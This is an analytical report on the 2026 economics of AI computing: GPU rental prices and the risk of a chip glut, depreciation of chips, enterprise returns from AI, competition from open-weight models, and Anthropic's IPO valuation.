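The suppliers that put $26 billion into Anthropic were counting on customers to keep paying high prices for computing. Griffin doubted that they would. His main worry about AI shares was that the supply of chips could overtake demand, and that investors expected each chip to earn money for too many years. When he said this, chip rental prices were higher than at the start of the year, and they were still high in early December, so there was no glut by then. But high prices during a shortage are a poor guide to prices in 2028, when many of the chips and data centres that companies ordered in 2026 will be running.

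### Empty seats and idle chips

According to 龙玥's account, Griffin compared renting out GPUs to selling airline seats. If a plane is flying anyway, he said, the airline makes money by selling an empty seat even for $20. Similarly, a GPU's owner pays for the chip, the building and the power connection before the first customer arrives, and running the chip afterwards costs little. An unused hour of computing, like an empty seat after take-off, can't be sold later.

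Suppose an hour on a chip costs its owner $2.50, of which $0.40 is for running it and $2.10 is for things the owner has already bought. If the market price falls to $1.00, the owner loses $1.50 an hour by renting the chip out but would lose $2.10 by switching it off, so the owner keeps renting it out. Other owners do the same, so almost no chips leave the market until the price gets close to $0.40, which is 84% below the full cost. If running costs made up $2.00 of the $2.50 instead, owners would start switching chips off once the price fell 20% below the full cost.

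Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) puts the running cost of an A100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2020, at about $0.40 an hour. Only $0.05 of that is electricity. The rest is rent for space in a data centre, which an owner with a long lease has to pay whether or not the chip is on. That owner is therefore better off renting out the chip at any price above $0.05 an hour than turning it off. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) likewise puts the floor under rental prices at "the poor alternative of leaving a powered rack dark".

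How far the price falls before it reaches the floor depends on how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If capacity grows from Q₀ to Q₁ and the price adjusts until buyers use all of it, the new price is:

P₁ = P₀ × (Q₀/Q₁)^(1/ε)

Suppose owners have 30% more capacity than buyers want at $2.50. If ε is 0.25, the price must fall to $0.88 before buyers take it all. If ε is 2, it only has to fall to $2.19. So prices would go into the free fall Griffin describes only if the surplus were enormous or buyers had little use for extra computing at any price. AI developers can usually find a use for cheap chips, such as training another model or running more experiments. But if investors stopped funding them, they would buy less however low the price went.

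### What chips rented for

The price record for Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI developers competed to rent in 2023, is long enough to include one slump. In the table below, the October 2026 figure comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the November figure from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and the rest from Zeoli. A spot price is the price for immediate use, without a long contract.

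| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | Market rent |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rent |

Rents fell by more than half between 2023 and early 2025. Even when rents were at their lowest, in October 2025, a one-year contract paid about four times the running cost, so the slump was severe but not a collapse. This is only weak evidence against Griffin, because AI companies were expanding quickly throughout, and he was asking what would happen if supply overtook demand on a larger scale.

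Different measures of the same chip's rental price can be far apart. On 16 October, shortly before Griffin's interview, the price for completed rentals was $2.74, up 4.6% in a month, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Anyone who compared advertised prices from one month with completed rentals from the next could wrongly report a slump.

Rents for Nvidia's newer B200 rose faster. InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives two estimates of the hourly rent at the start of December. Ornn, a company that compiles rental prices, put it at $8.92, up 40% in three months. The research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, up 20% over the same period.

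Rents rose less on longer contracts. Between May and November, B200 spot rents rose by 28%, rents on one-year contracts by 22% and rents on two-year contracts by 14%, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. People who sign for two years seem to expect the shortage to ease somewhat, but not enough for rents to come close to collapsing.

On Monday 26 October Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, backed Griffin's warning in a one-line post on X. The post offered no new evidence. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* (2026) noted that rental prices did not yet indicate an oversupply. But both men were talking about the future, so October's prices could not prove them wrong.

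Three days earlier, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, had replied to people who thought old chips were becoming worthless. Its *Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026) showed that every GPU model in Ornn's data, including the A100, cost more to rent than in January. This is good evidence that old chips are not yet obsolete, but Griffin had already said that they still rented for very high prices. He doubted that this would continue for another five or six years.

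### Signs of spare capacity in November

Some sellers had trouble finding customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who thought some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use.

*SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX cut the price it charges to rent out Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. SpaceX seems to have given up a premium over the market price, rather than started a collapse, since a B300 rented for $10.85 in the last week of November.

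In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, which added to the supply because cloud companies had to find other customers for those chips. The head of General Compute, which rents out chips, estimated that this might return about one gigawatt of computing to the market and thought that was too little to cause a serious glut. Ornn saw a small, one-off fall in prices for rentals without a contract.

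Andreessen Horowitz's partners estimate that new data centres will need about 44 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while the grid will probably add only about 25, as 董静 reports in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*. A shortage of power delays data centres and keeps chip rents high, because chips without power don't add to the supply available to rent.

A power shortage could also leave companies with servers and nowhere to put them. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) raises this danger, which may explain how sellers could have unsold servers while most rents were rising. A glut of chips would then come before a glut of computing, and would hurt Nvidia first, as customers postponed orders. Rents might fall only later, when power became available and the stored chips all reached the rental market at once.

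### How many years a chip earns money

Griffin's second argument was about the life of each chip. A company that buys a chip does not deduct the whole cost from its profit in the year it pays. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, and each year's share is called depreciation. Take a chip that costs $36,000 and brings in $10,000 a year after running costs:

| Expected life | Yearly depreciation | Reported yearly profit |
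|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12,000 | –$2,000 |
| 6 years | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 9 years | $4,000 | $6,000 |

Changing the expected life from six years to nine raises reported profit by half, although the company receives the same cash. If the chip is worthless after six years, the company still has $12,000 of its cost on the books and must deduct it all from profit at once.

Burry had used this argument against the big cloud companies a year earlier. In a post on X in November 2025, he estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that Nvidia brings out new chips every two or three years, so the companies had no good reason to assume longer useful lives. His timing was poor, because one-year H100 contracts had reached their lowest price the month before and cost 38% more by March.

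Cloud companies mostly spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its to five and a half. Cape Fear Advisors reports that lenders to CoreWeave, one of the largest companies that rent out AI chips, agreed to six years and assumed no resale value at the end. The seven to nine years that worried Griffin are longer than any of these. He was criticising investors' forecasts more than the companies' accounts. In those forecasts, a chip still earns good money in its ninth year.

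Chips can physically last that long. In September Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, nine years after Nvidia released them. Counting from the release date slightly overstates their working life, since a P100 that Google bought three years after release would have worked for only six years. Zeoli also cites records from an American supercomputing centre, which had to replace fewer than 1% of its A100s and H100s a year.

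Falling rents are a bigger problem for investors than broken chips. An A100 chip rented for $4.10 an hour in 2020 and for between $1.02 and $1.58 in 2026, a fall of about 18% a year. The 2026 price is still around three times the chip's running cost, and in August CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029. But an investor who expected the 2020 price to last would have paid far too much for the chips.

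If a chip earns a constant rental income for nine years and the investor requires a 10% return, years seven to nine provide 24% of its value today. If the income falls by 18% a year instead, the chip is worth 42% less, and the last three years provide only 11% of that lower value. The falling income therefore costs the investor considerably more than losing the last three years of constant income would.

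Zeoli's model suggests that cloud companies could report noticeably lower margins just because they had stopped expanding, even if rents followed the path they expected. An H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, should bring in about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. Depreciation is the same every year, so chips look very profitable when new and much less so later. In the model, depreciation uses up 31% of income after running costs in a fleet that grows by 50% a year, and 40% in one that has stopped growing. Investors might easily mistake the lower margins for a sign of a glut.

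### The fibre that nobody used

Griffin compared the danger to the "dark fibre" of about 2000. In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid far more optical cable than their customers needed. Much of it stayed unused, the price of carrying data collapsed, and builders such as Global Crossing went bankrupt.

AI computing resembles fibre in several ways. Both cost a lot to install and little to run, and in both cases companies borrowed heavily to build for customers they expected later. Engineers learned to send much more data through each strand of fibre, which added capacity without new cables. Newer chips and better software now do the same for data centres. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent telecoms companies the money to buy their products, and 中财网 reports that Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers.

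Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, thinks the comparison with dark fibre is wrong. He told an audience in August that companies had laid the fibre speculatively, whereas buyers now order nearly every GPU before it is made. His firm had just announced a fund for investing in AI infrastructure, which gave him an interest in saying this. But he was right that present capacity is in use. Zeoli cites Alphabet's head of infrastructure, who said in October 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully used.

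Advance orders are weaker evidence, because a cloud company that orders chips is guessing what its customers will want in two years. Telecoms companies made the same kind of guess about data traffic. Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion are also advance orders, and it can pay for them only if it grows quickly.

Chips also age much faster than fibre. A telecoms company could leave a cable unused for ten years and then start using it, but a GPU that sits idle for five years has missed most of the time in which it could earn money. A chip glut would therefore leave less of value behind. That weakens the hopeful part of Griffin's argument, that a burst bubble leaves technology that later businesses can build on. The buildings and power lines would still be useful, though.

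A chip glut could be short if demand grew quickly. If owners had 30% too much capacity and stopped buying chips, demand growing by 50% a year would use up the surplus in about eight months. At 10% a year, that would take nearly three years, and by then many of the idle chips would be out of date.

### Who would lose from a glut

Chip owners would lose first, but how much depends on when they bought. In Zeoli's example, the owner of an H100 recovered its $40,000 cost within about a year and a half. At early December's rents, a cloud company could recover the price of a B200 in about nine months, according to 中财网. The danger is greatest for companies that buy in 2027 expecting these rents to last. At the contract rental price of October 2025, recovering the H100's $40,000 cost would have taken five years.

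Long contracts delay the losses, because CoreWeave collects the agreed rent until a contract ends, as long as the customer can pay. Zeoli notes that lenders usually want to be repaid within that time. But Microsoft provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and also competes with it, so at renewal it could demand a much lower price or leave. CoreWeave could not easily sell its chips in response, because its loan agreements restrict such sales.

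Other companies have less time. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reported in October that Nebius, which also rents out chips, had taken a 364-day loan from Citi while participants in the market for riskier corporate bonds waited for the midterm elections. When the loan comes due, Nebius will have to repay or replace it, and new lenders will want to know what its chips are earning.

A glut would partly help Anthropic, which rents most of its computing. The company would pay less for new capacity, such as the short-term contracts that cost it $5 billion in the third quarter, but would still owe the old prices on its existing commitments.

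A glut of AI chips could save Anthropic billions and still leave it worse off, because a new competitor could buy all its computing at the lower price. Critics thought Anthropic could not cancel about 65% of its commitments. Suppose a developer has fixed that share of its computing at $2.50 an hour, and the market price falls to $1.00. If it buys the other 35% at the market price, it pays $1.98 on average, 21% less than before, while the new competitor pays $1.00 for everything. If their models are equally good, the competitor can charge so little that the older company loses money.

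Anthropic's competitors might not need their own models. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn argues that demand for these models keeps old GPUs useful. If so, the customers keeping old chips in use would often be people who had decided not to pay for Claude.

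Anthropic has some room to adjust. Parekh reports that it was returning rented chips in late November, apparently on 90 days' notice. It will have less room as it replaces short-term rentals with its own infrastructure, because it will take on more of the fixed costs that make a glut dangerous for chip owners.

The cause of a chip glut would matter as much to Anthropic as its size. If builders added chips faster than a growing market needed them, Anthropic could expand cheaply. If the glut came from businesses cutting back on AI, chips would also be cheap, but Anthropic would be losing customers and would have to meet its commitments out of falling revenue.

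*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose during the year while the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge for their models, fell. Developers can cover the higher rents as long as newer chips and better software produce more tokens per hour, or customers buy many more tokens. But 中财网 reports that some firms tracking AI use had seen its growth slow. If customers don't buy enough tokens to cover the higher rents, developers will rent fewer chips, and Griffin's surplus could appear even if nobody builds another data centre.

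## Whether businesses get enough value to keep paying

Griffin was worried about chips because he was worried about customers. He said American companies had been "very uneven" in getting value from AI models, and Hedgeweek reports that he also thought they were looking harder at what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic. Surveys and productivity figures from 2026 support both remarks, but they don't show that customers are about to stop paying, because a small minority of companies does most of the buying.

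### What companies report

Three central banks and Macquarie University ran the largest survey, which asked nearly 6,000 chief executives and senior finance managers in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69% of the businesses used AI. But about 80% had seen no effect on productivity, and the executives expected a gain of only 1.4% over the next three years, according to TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026). The survey ended just before Anthropic's extraordinary spring, so it is weak evidence of what customers got for the money they spent later.

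A more recent survey of American executives was somewhat more encouraging. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Executives thought AI had made their firms more productive, and expected larger gains in finance and highly skilled services. The researchers measured smaller gains than executives perceived. Fortune (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's researchers attributed this gap to "delayed output realizations", meaning that extra sales take time to follow. Executives may also overrate a technology they chose to buy.

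In June the consulting firm Bain published a survey of nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), 40% of them reported disappointing savings from AI. Bain has an interest in this finding because it sells advice to such companies. But Altman, whose company sells AI, told CNBC that worry about costs was "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

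Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, explained the unevenness to the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July by dividing companies into three groups. Most barely use AI. Some have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use it and have no extra output yet. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot.

If Furman is roughly right, a survey of typical companies is a poor guide to Anthropic's revenue. Sacra reports that 74% of that revenue came from about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months. They spent about $2.2 million each on average. Anthropic can grow for some time while most companies get nothing from AI, as long as these customers benefit. But to reach the revenue that would justify its share price, it will probably need business from many of the companies that have so far gained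 little from AI.

### Time saved and profit gained

Many favourable estimates of AI's value start from the hours it saves. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cautions that some of them assume workers use all of that time productively. Suppose an employee costs $50 an hour and saves two hours a week, or 96 hours over a working year. That time is worth $4,800, and one of Anthropic's premium seats for teams costs $1,200 a year, so the employer seems to gain $3,600.

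But the employer still pays the same salary, so it gains only if the employee uses the saved time for work that brings in money, or if the company can manage with fewer people. If a quarter of the saved hours go into such work, the gain is $1,200 and the company just breaks even. Baslandze and colleagues found that gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs, which may be why they are slow to appear in company accounts.

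Competition can also take away the profit from using AI. If two law firms both use it to review contracts in half the time, each can charge less to win clients, so the clients benefit and the firms may end up no more profitable than before. Yet neither firm can cancel its subscription without being undercut by the other. A company may therefore keep paying for AI that has never raised its profit. Griffin's complaint about uneven benefits is a better reason to doubt the value of shares in companies that use AI than to expect Anthropic's sales to fall.

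### How large the gains are in the whole economy

In November, Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). These figures measure spending on AI and don't depend on whether anyone has found a use for it. He left out productivity gains, calling the signs of them "debatable and not large".

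Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in the summer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on productivity appeared small so far, and that the recent pickup in American productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more pessimistic and told Yicai that there had been no AI miracle in the figures.

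In July, Furman guessed that AI might have added about 0.5% to American productivity since 2019, which would be worth about $150 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion. Sacra estimated that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $80 billion at the end of October, part of it from abroad. The productivity gain so far could therefore plausibly pay for today's AI, but it would leave rather little for customers after they had also paid OpenAI and other providers.

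Anthropic's share price requires much more. To justify buying at $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $322 billion within five years, even with a generous 30% profit margin. If AI suppliers keep a third of the value they create and Anthropic gets half of that, AI would have to create about $1.9 trillion of value a year. That equals 6% of the American economy, though less would have to come from America if foreign customers bought a lot. Furman's best guess was that yearly productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%. If AI accounted for all of that increase, it would add about 5% to the economy in five years. The price was therefore not absurd by his forecast, but AI would have to add roughly ten times as much to the economy as he thought it had by July.

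### How customers cut their bills

A subscription that costs $1,200 a year rarely alarms a finance department. The shocks come from paying by use, which accounts for 79% of Anthropic's revenue. An AI agent reads files, runs tests and tries again, and the customer pays for every token. Suppose that one programming task takes five million tokens of reading and 200,000 of writing. At the list prices Sacra gives, it costs $60 with Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most expensive models, and $12 with the cheaper Sonnet 5.5. An engineer who starts ten such tasks on each of 230 working days will run up a bill of $138,000 with Fable or $27,600 with Sonnet. (Discounts for rereading the same material would lower both.)

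Landymore mentions a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. Customers responded to high bills by setting spending limits and sending simple work to cheaper models, many of them downloadable open-weight models from China. 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026) reports that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, gave tasks to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 first and used Anthropic's Fable 5 only for the difficult ones.

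This kind of sorting costs Anthropic more than it saves the customer. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on Claude, $60,000 of it on simple work. If an open model does that work for a fifth of the price, as in Ornn's comparison, the company pays $12,000 for it and saves $48,000, while Anthropic loses $60,000 in revenue. The company would have to give Claude two and a half times as much difficult work to make up for that lost revenue.

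Open models can also hold down Anthropic's prices when nobody switches. The analyst Nick Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that they don't need to win market share to do this. If an open model does a task for c, and Claude's better work is worth an extra d to the customer, the most Anthropic can charge is:

p = c + d

For a legal contract, d might be $50, because a lawyer would spend an hour less correcting mistakes. For sorting customer emails, which both models do correctly nearly every time, d might be a fraction of a cent. As open models improve, d shrinks for one kind of task after another, and Anthropic can keep its prices up only by improving at least as fast.

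Besides price, some customers may consider other AI providers because they fear that Anthropic will start selling a product that competes with theirs. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, according to Sacra.

In August most companies were still only experimenting with open-weight models. Scott Likens, an AI engineer at the accounting firm PwC, said clients constantly asked about them but "I don't see it at scale at this point" (Kulp 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). A month later the *Financial Times* reported that the switch to these models was spreading beyond Silicon Valley to American industry generally, according to the South Korean newspaper *Financial News*.

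### Chinese models in American companies

The best documented examples come from Congress. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The inquiry found that American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The two Republican chairmen consider the models a security risk and wanted to warn about them. Because the inquiry covered only three companies, it can illustrate how businesses use these models but not how many do.

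Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

Anthropic lost little money, despite the size of these numbers. If Sonnet 5.5 read 3,000 tokens and wrote 200 for each summary, all 250,000 would cost about $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. Anthropic earned that much about every six minutes in the third quarter. Cursor is a more serious case, because programming is one of the main reasons people buy Claude. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built its own programming model, Composer 2.5, on a Chinese model from Moonshot AI.

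Open models are free to download, so spending records can miss them almost completely. Carollo and colleagues cite data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, in which fewer than 6% of businesses used platforms associated with open models. A company like Airbnb that runs Qwen on rented servers might not appear in that figure. The first visible sign of a large shift to open models could be slower growth at Anthropic.

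Washington might restrict Chinese models, and the committees report that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. Either change would help Anthropic a little. But the chairmen also want American developers to offer open models, and Meta released a large one in October. Customers who want to pay less for simple work don't much care which country a model comes from, so they could use American open models instead.

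### The warning from Jefferies

Chris Wood, head of global equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the switch to cheap models could ruin the companies that paid for the data centres. In October he predicted that the boom would most likely end with American investors losing huge amounts of capital while businesses moved to Chinese open models, according to 龙玥's *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”*. He gave much the same warning in July, according to Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026).

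Wood relied on figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among competing models. In the last full week of September, the leading Chinese models there processed 76 trillion tokens and the leading American ones 14 trillion. The Chinese figure had been about 4 trillion at the end of April. He also cited an index in which the average price of a token had fallen by 52% since May.

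OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while large companies mostly buy from Anthropic directly or through a cloud company. Carollo and colleagues reasonably think OpenRouter's users may be an early signal of what others will do, but these users don't represent all customers. Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. Pipeline's *Chinese AI Models Now Up to 90% Cheaper than US Rivals* reports that Chinese models cost up to 90% less to run. If American tokens sold for ten times as much as Chinese ones, American models would still have taken about 65% of the money spent on the leading models that week.

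The rest of Wood's argument was about credit. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle had $2.34 trillion of unfilled orders at the end of June, about half of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. He compared this to the lending before the 2008 crisis, because the cloud companies are building for two customers who may not be able to pay. He said both were still burning cash, which was wrong about Anthropic's operations. But he was right that the orders depend heavily on two companies, so a price war over tokens could hurt shareholders who own no stake in an AI developer.

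### Why spending could keep rising

Jefferies had made part of the opposite case in June, arguing that cheap models would threaten premium prices but increase demand for computing because more businesses would find uses for AI, according to China Money Network's *China’s Cheaper AI Models Challenge Western Leaders in the Enterprise Market* (2026). Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

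Expensive models can share in this growth. Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens, 40 million of them from a premium model at $4 per million and the rest from a cheap one at 40 cents. A year later they buy 300 million at the same prices, but only 15% come from the premium model. The average price has fallen by almost half and the premium model has lost most of its market share, yet sales of the premium model have risen from 40 million tokens to 45 million. Anthropic's revenue can therefore grow despite a fall in the average price like the one Wood cited.

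Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter despite its price cuts, and would have grown by about 52% without them. Customers' commitments to future purchases rose from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion during the quarter. The new contracts suggest that these customers do not plan to leave, although the total is still tiny compared with Anthropic's own commitments.

Models are also taking on longer tasks, and an agent that works for a day uses far more tokens than one that answers a question. The work can be worth the expense. PwC reported using Claude to cut one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, although PwC sells Claude as part of its consulting and benefits from such reports. Companies that have learned to use agents well may want to give them much more to do. A fixed budget will still limit how much a company uses them, but agents that do more work per dollar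 make it easier to stay within that budget.

### Telling a pause from a limit

Customers who are cutting waste may spend less for a few months and then more, once they know which uses are worth paying for. Customers who have run out of worthwhile uses will not come back. Both would have produced a summer like Anthropic's, in which revenue seems to have grown very little after July. Its revenue can be split into three parts:

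R = N × q × p

Here N is the number of customers, q the tokens each one uses and p the average price per token. In a pause, q stops growing for a quarter or two while customers stay, then rises again when new budgets or better models arrive. At a limit, q stays flat even as p falls. If p falls by 20% and customers use only 10% more tokens, revenue per customer falls by 12%. Anthropic has not published q and p in a form that lets outsiders check this, but its estimate of what price cuts cost each quarter gives a rough idea.

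The net revenue retention that Anthropic does publish compares spending with a year earlier, so it would be slow to show that spending had reached a limit. If every customer had frozen spending at the level of the third quarter of 2026, revenue in the first quarter of 2027 would still be about 3.6 times what it was a year before, and retention would look excellent after half a year without growth. A comparison with the previous quarter would show immediately that growth had stopped.

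The spending of Anthropic's oldest large customers would be even more revealing, because they have had the most time to find good uses and test cheaper models. If a company that started using Claude heavily in 2025 is still spending more each quarter in 2027, a slowdown among newer customers is probably temporary. If its bill has levelled off as it moves more of its work to open models, newer customers are likely to do the same.

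## Anthropic's valuation from August to December 2026

As doubts about chips and customers spread in October, the valuation investors expected for Anthropic fell from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, as might happen when a bubble begins to burst. By 7 December the share price valued the company at about $2.1 trillion, so the fall had fully reversed in less than two months.

### Expectations, terms and prices

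Anthropic did not give a share price until 10 November. When it submitted its confidential draft on 1 June, it announced that it had not yet set the price or the number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). Rijo found the price still blank in the amended filing of 2 November. The earlier figures came from journalists who had talked to investors and bankers. Anthropic never published a $2 trillion target that it could have missed.

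| Date (2026) | Share price | Valuation | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | – | $965 billion | Press report of a private sale |
| August | – | about $2 trillion | Press report |
| Mid-October | – | $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion | Press reports |
| 14 October | – | about $1.5 trillion | Press report |
| 26 October | – | $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion | Press report |
| 6 November | – | $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion | Press report |
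| 10 November | $70 to $78 | up to $1.4 trillion | Company filing |
| 18 November | $83 | about $1.5 trillion | Company filing |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | Market price |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.47 trillion | Market price |
| 3 December, close | $119.68 | $2.15 trillion | Market price |
| 7 December, close | $115.68 | $2.08 trillion | Market price |

The valuations for the market prices assume 18 billion shares, the number that the final terms imply.

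Before the listing, investors put in money only at the May valuation, which Fiegerman reported in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) gives the figures for August and 26 October, and Nolan gives the wide range for mid-October. The 14 October figure comes from an investor meeting in San Francisco, where many attendees were talking about $1.5 trillion, according to 财联社's *Anthropic，估值预期大幅下调* (2026). *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion as Major Investors Balk* (2026) cites Bloomberg's range for 6 November and adds that one large investor had suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion.

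The August figures came from backers who already owned shares and stood to gain from a high price, but by November the figures came mostly from would-be buyers, who benefit from a lower one. Part of the drop may therefore be the usual gap between asking prices and offers. That gap can't explain the whole drop, because 财联社 reports that some existing shareholders were also lowering their estimates in October.

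### One share price, three valuations

The $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing was fully diluted, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so it included shares promised to staff. Once trading began, many market data services counted only existing shares. On 24 November the price briefly touched $75.61. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a Dow Jones valuation of $999.5 billion at that moment, which implies 13.2 billion shares.

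A third count is smaller still. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding on the first day, although the market value on the same page implied 13.2 billion. The smaller number probably leaves out the Class N shares, which carry no vote and belong mostly to Anthropic's business partners. At the closing price of 7 December, the three counts give very different valuations:

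| Shares included | Number | Value at $115.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Probably Class A only | 7.58 billion | $0.88 trillion |
| All issued shares | 13.2 billion | $1.53 trillion |
| Issued and promised shares | 18 billion | $2.08 trillion |

Anthropic's share price had risen by 41% by 8 December, but *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (Moadel, 2026) put the company's value near $905 billion that day, 40% below the $1.5 trillion at its listing, apparently because it used the smallest share count.

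A valuation after a listing also includes the cash the company has just raised, which for Anthropic was about $105 billion at the offer price. That cash alone would have raised its valuation from $965 billion in May to about $1.07 trillion. Press reports of the $2 trillion valuation don't make clear how much new money, or how many promised shares, it included.

### How $64.4 billion became $81 billion

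The sums raised differ for a simpler reason, which is that Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned and charged more for them.

| Stage | Shares sold | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of 10 November, top of the range | 825 million | $78 | $64.4 billion |
| Final terms of 18 November | 980 million | $83 | $81.3 billion |
| After the banks used their option | 1,127 million | $83 | $93.5 billion |
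| With the private sale to suppliers | – | – | $119.5 billion |

The total rose by $17 billion between the first two rows, with only $4.1 billion coming from charging $5 more for the original 825 million shares and the other $12.9 billion from selling 155 million additional shares. The last total is from *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

The banks may have considered a higher range before they announced the plan. According to emails that Reuters saw and Dina describes, they received preliminary terms for a $69.3 billion sale on the night of Monday 9 November, and soon afterwards a retraction. That total equals 825 million shares at $84 each, a dollar more than the final price.

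### Why the expected price fell

On Wednesday 14 October, Anthropic showed investors that its revenue had grown by about 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply the same day. Borrowing was getting more expensive for the whole industry, and two companies that hoped to profit from the demand for power and data centres had already dropped or postponed their listings. The talk of a $1.5 trillion valuation came after all of this, so its timing doesn't show how much it was due to Anthropic's slower growth and how much to the falling market.

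A fall in the stock market almost certainly caused the next drop in Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic published its full third-quarter results on 2 November, and for the next few days bankers were still hearing valuations of $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell by 6.4%. By the next day investors were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, though Anthropic had released no new results in between. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout* mentioned the possibility of a smaller or later listing.

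That step also gives a rough idea of how strongly Anthropic's expected price reacted to the market. The middle of the range fell by 14%, a little over twice as much as the index. At the same ratio, the index would have had to fall by nearly 12% in October to take Anthropic from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. It probably had not fallen that far by the 14th. The broader Nasdaq Composite lost 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November, but without the two worst days, both in November, it would have lost roughly 8%. Something besides the market therefore probably lowered Anthropic's valuation, and the most likely causes are slower growth and the rising cost of capital.

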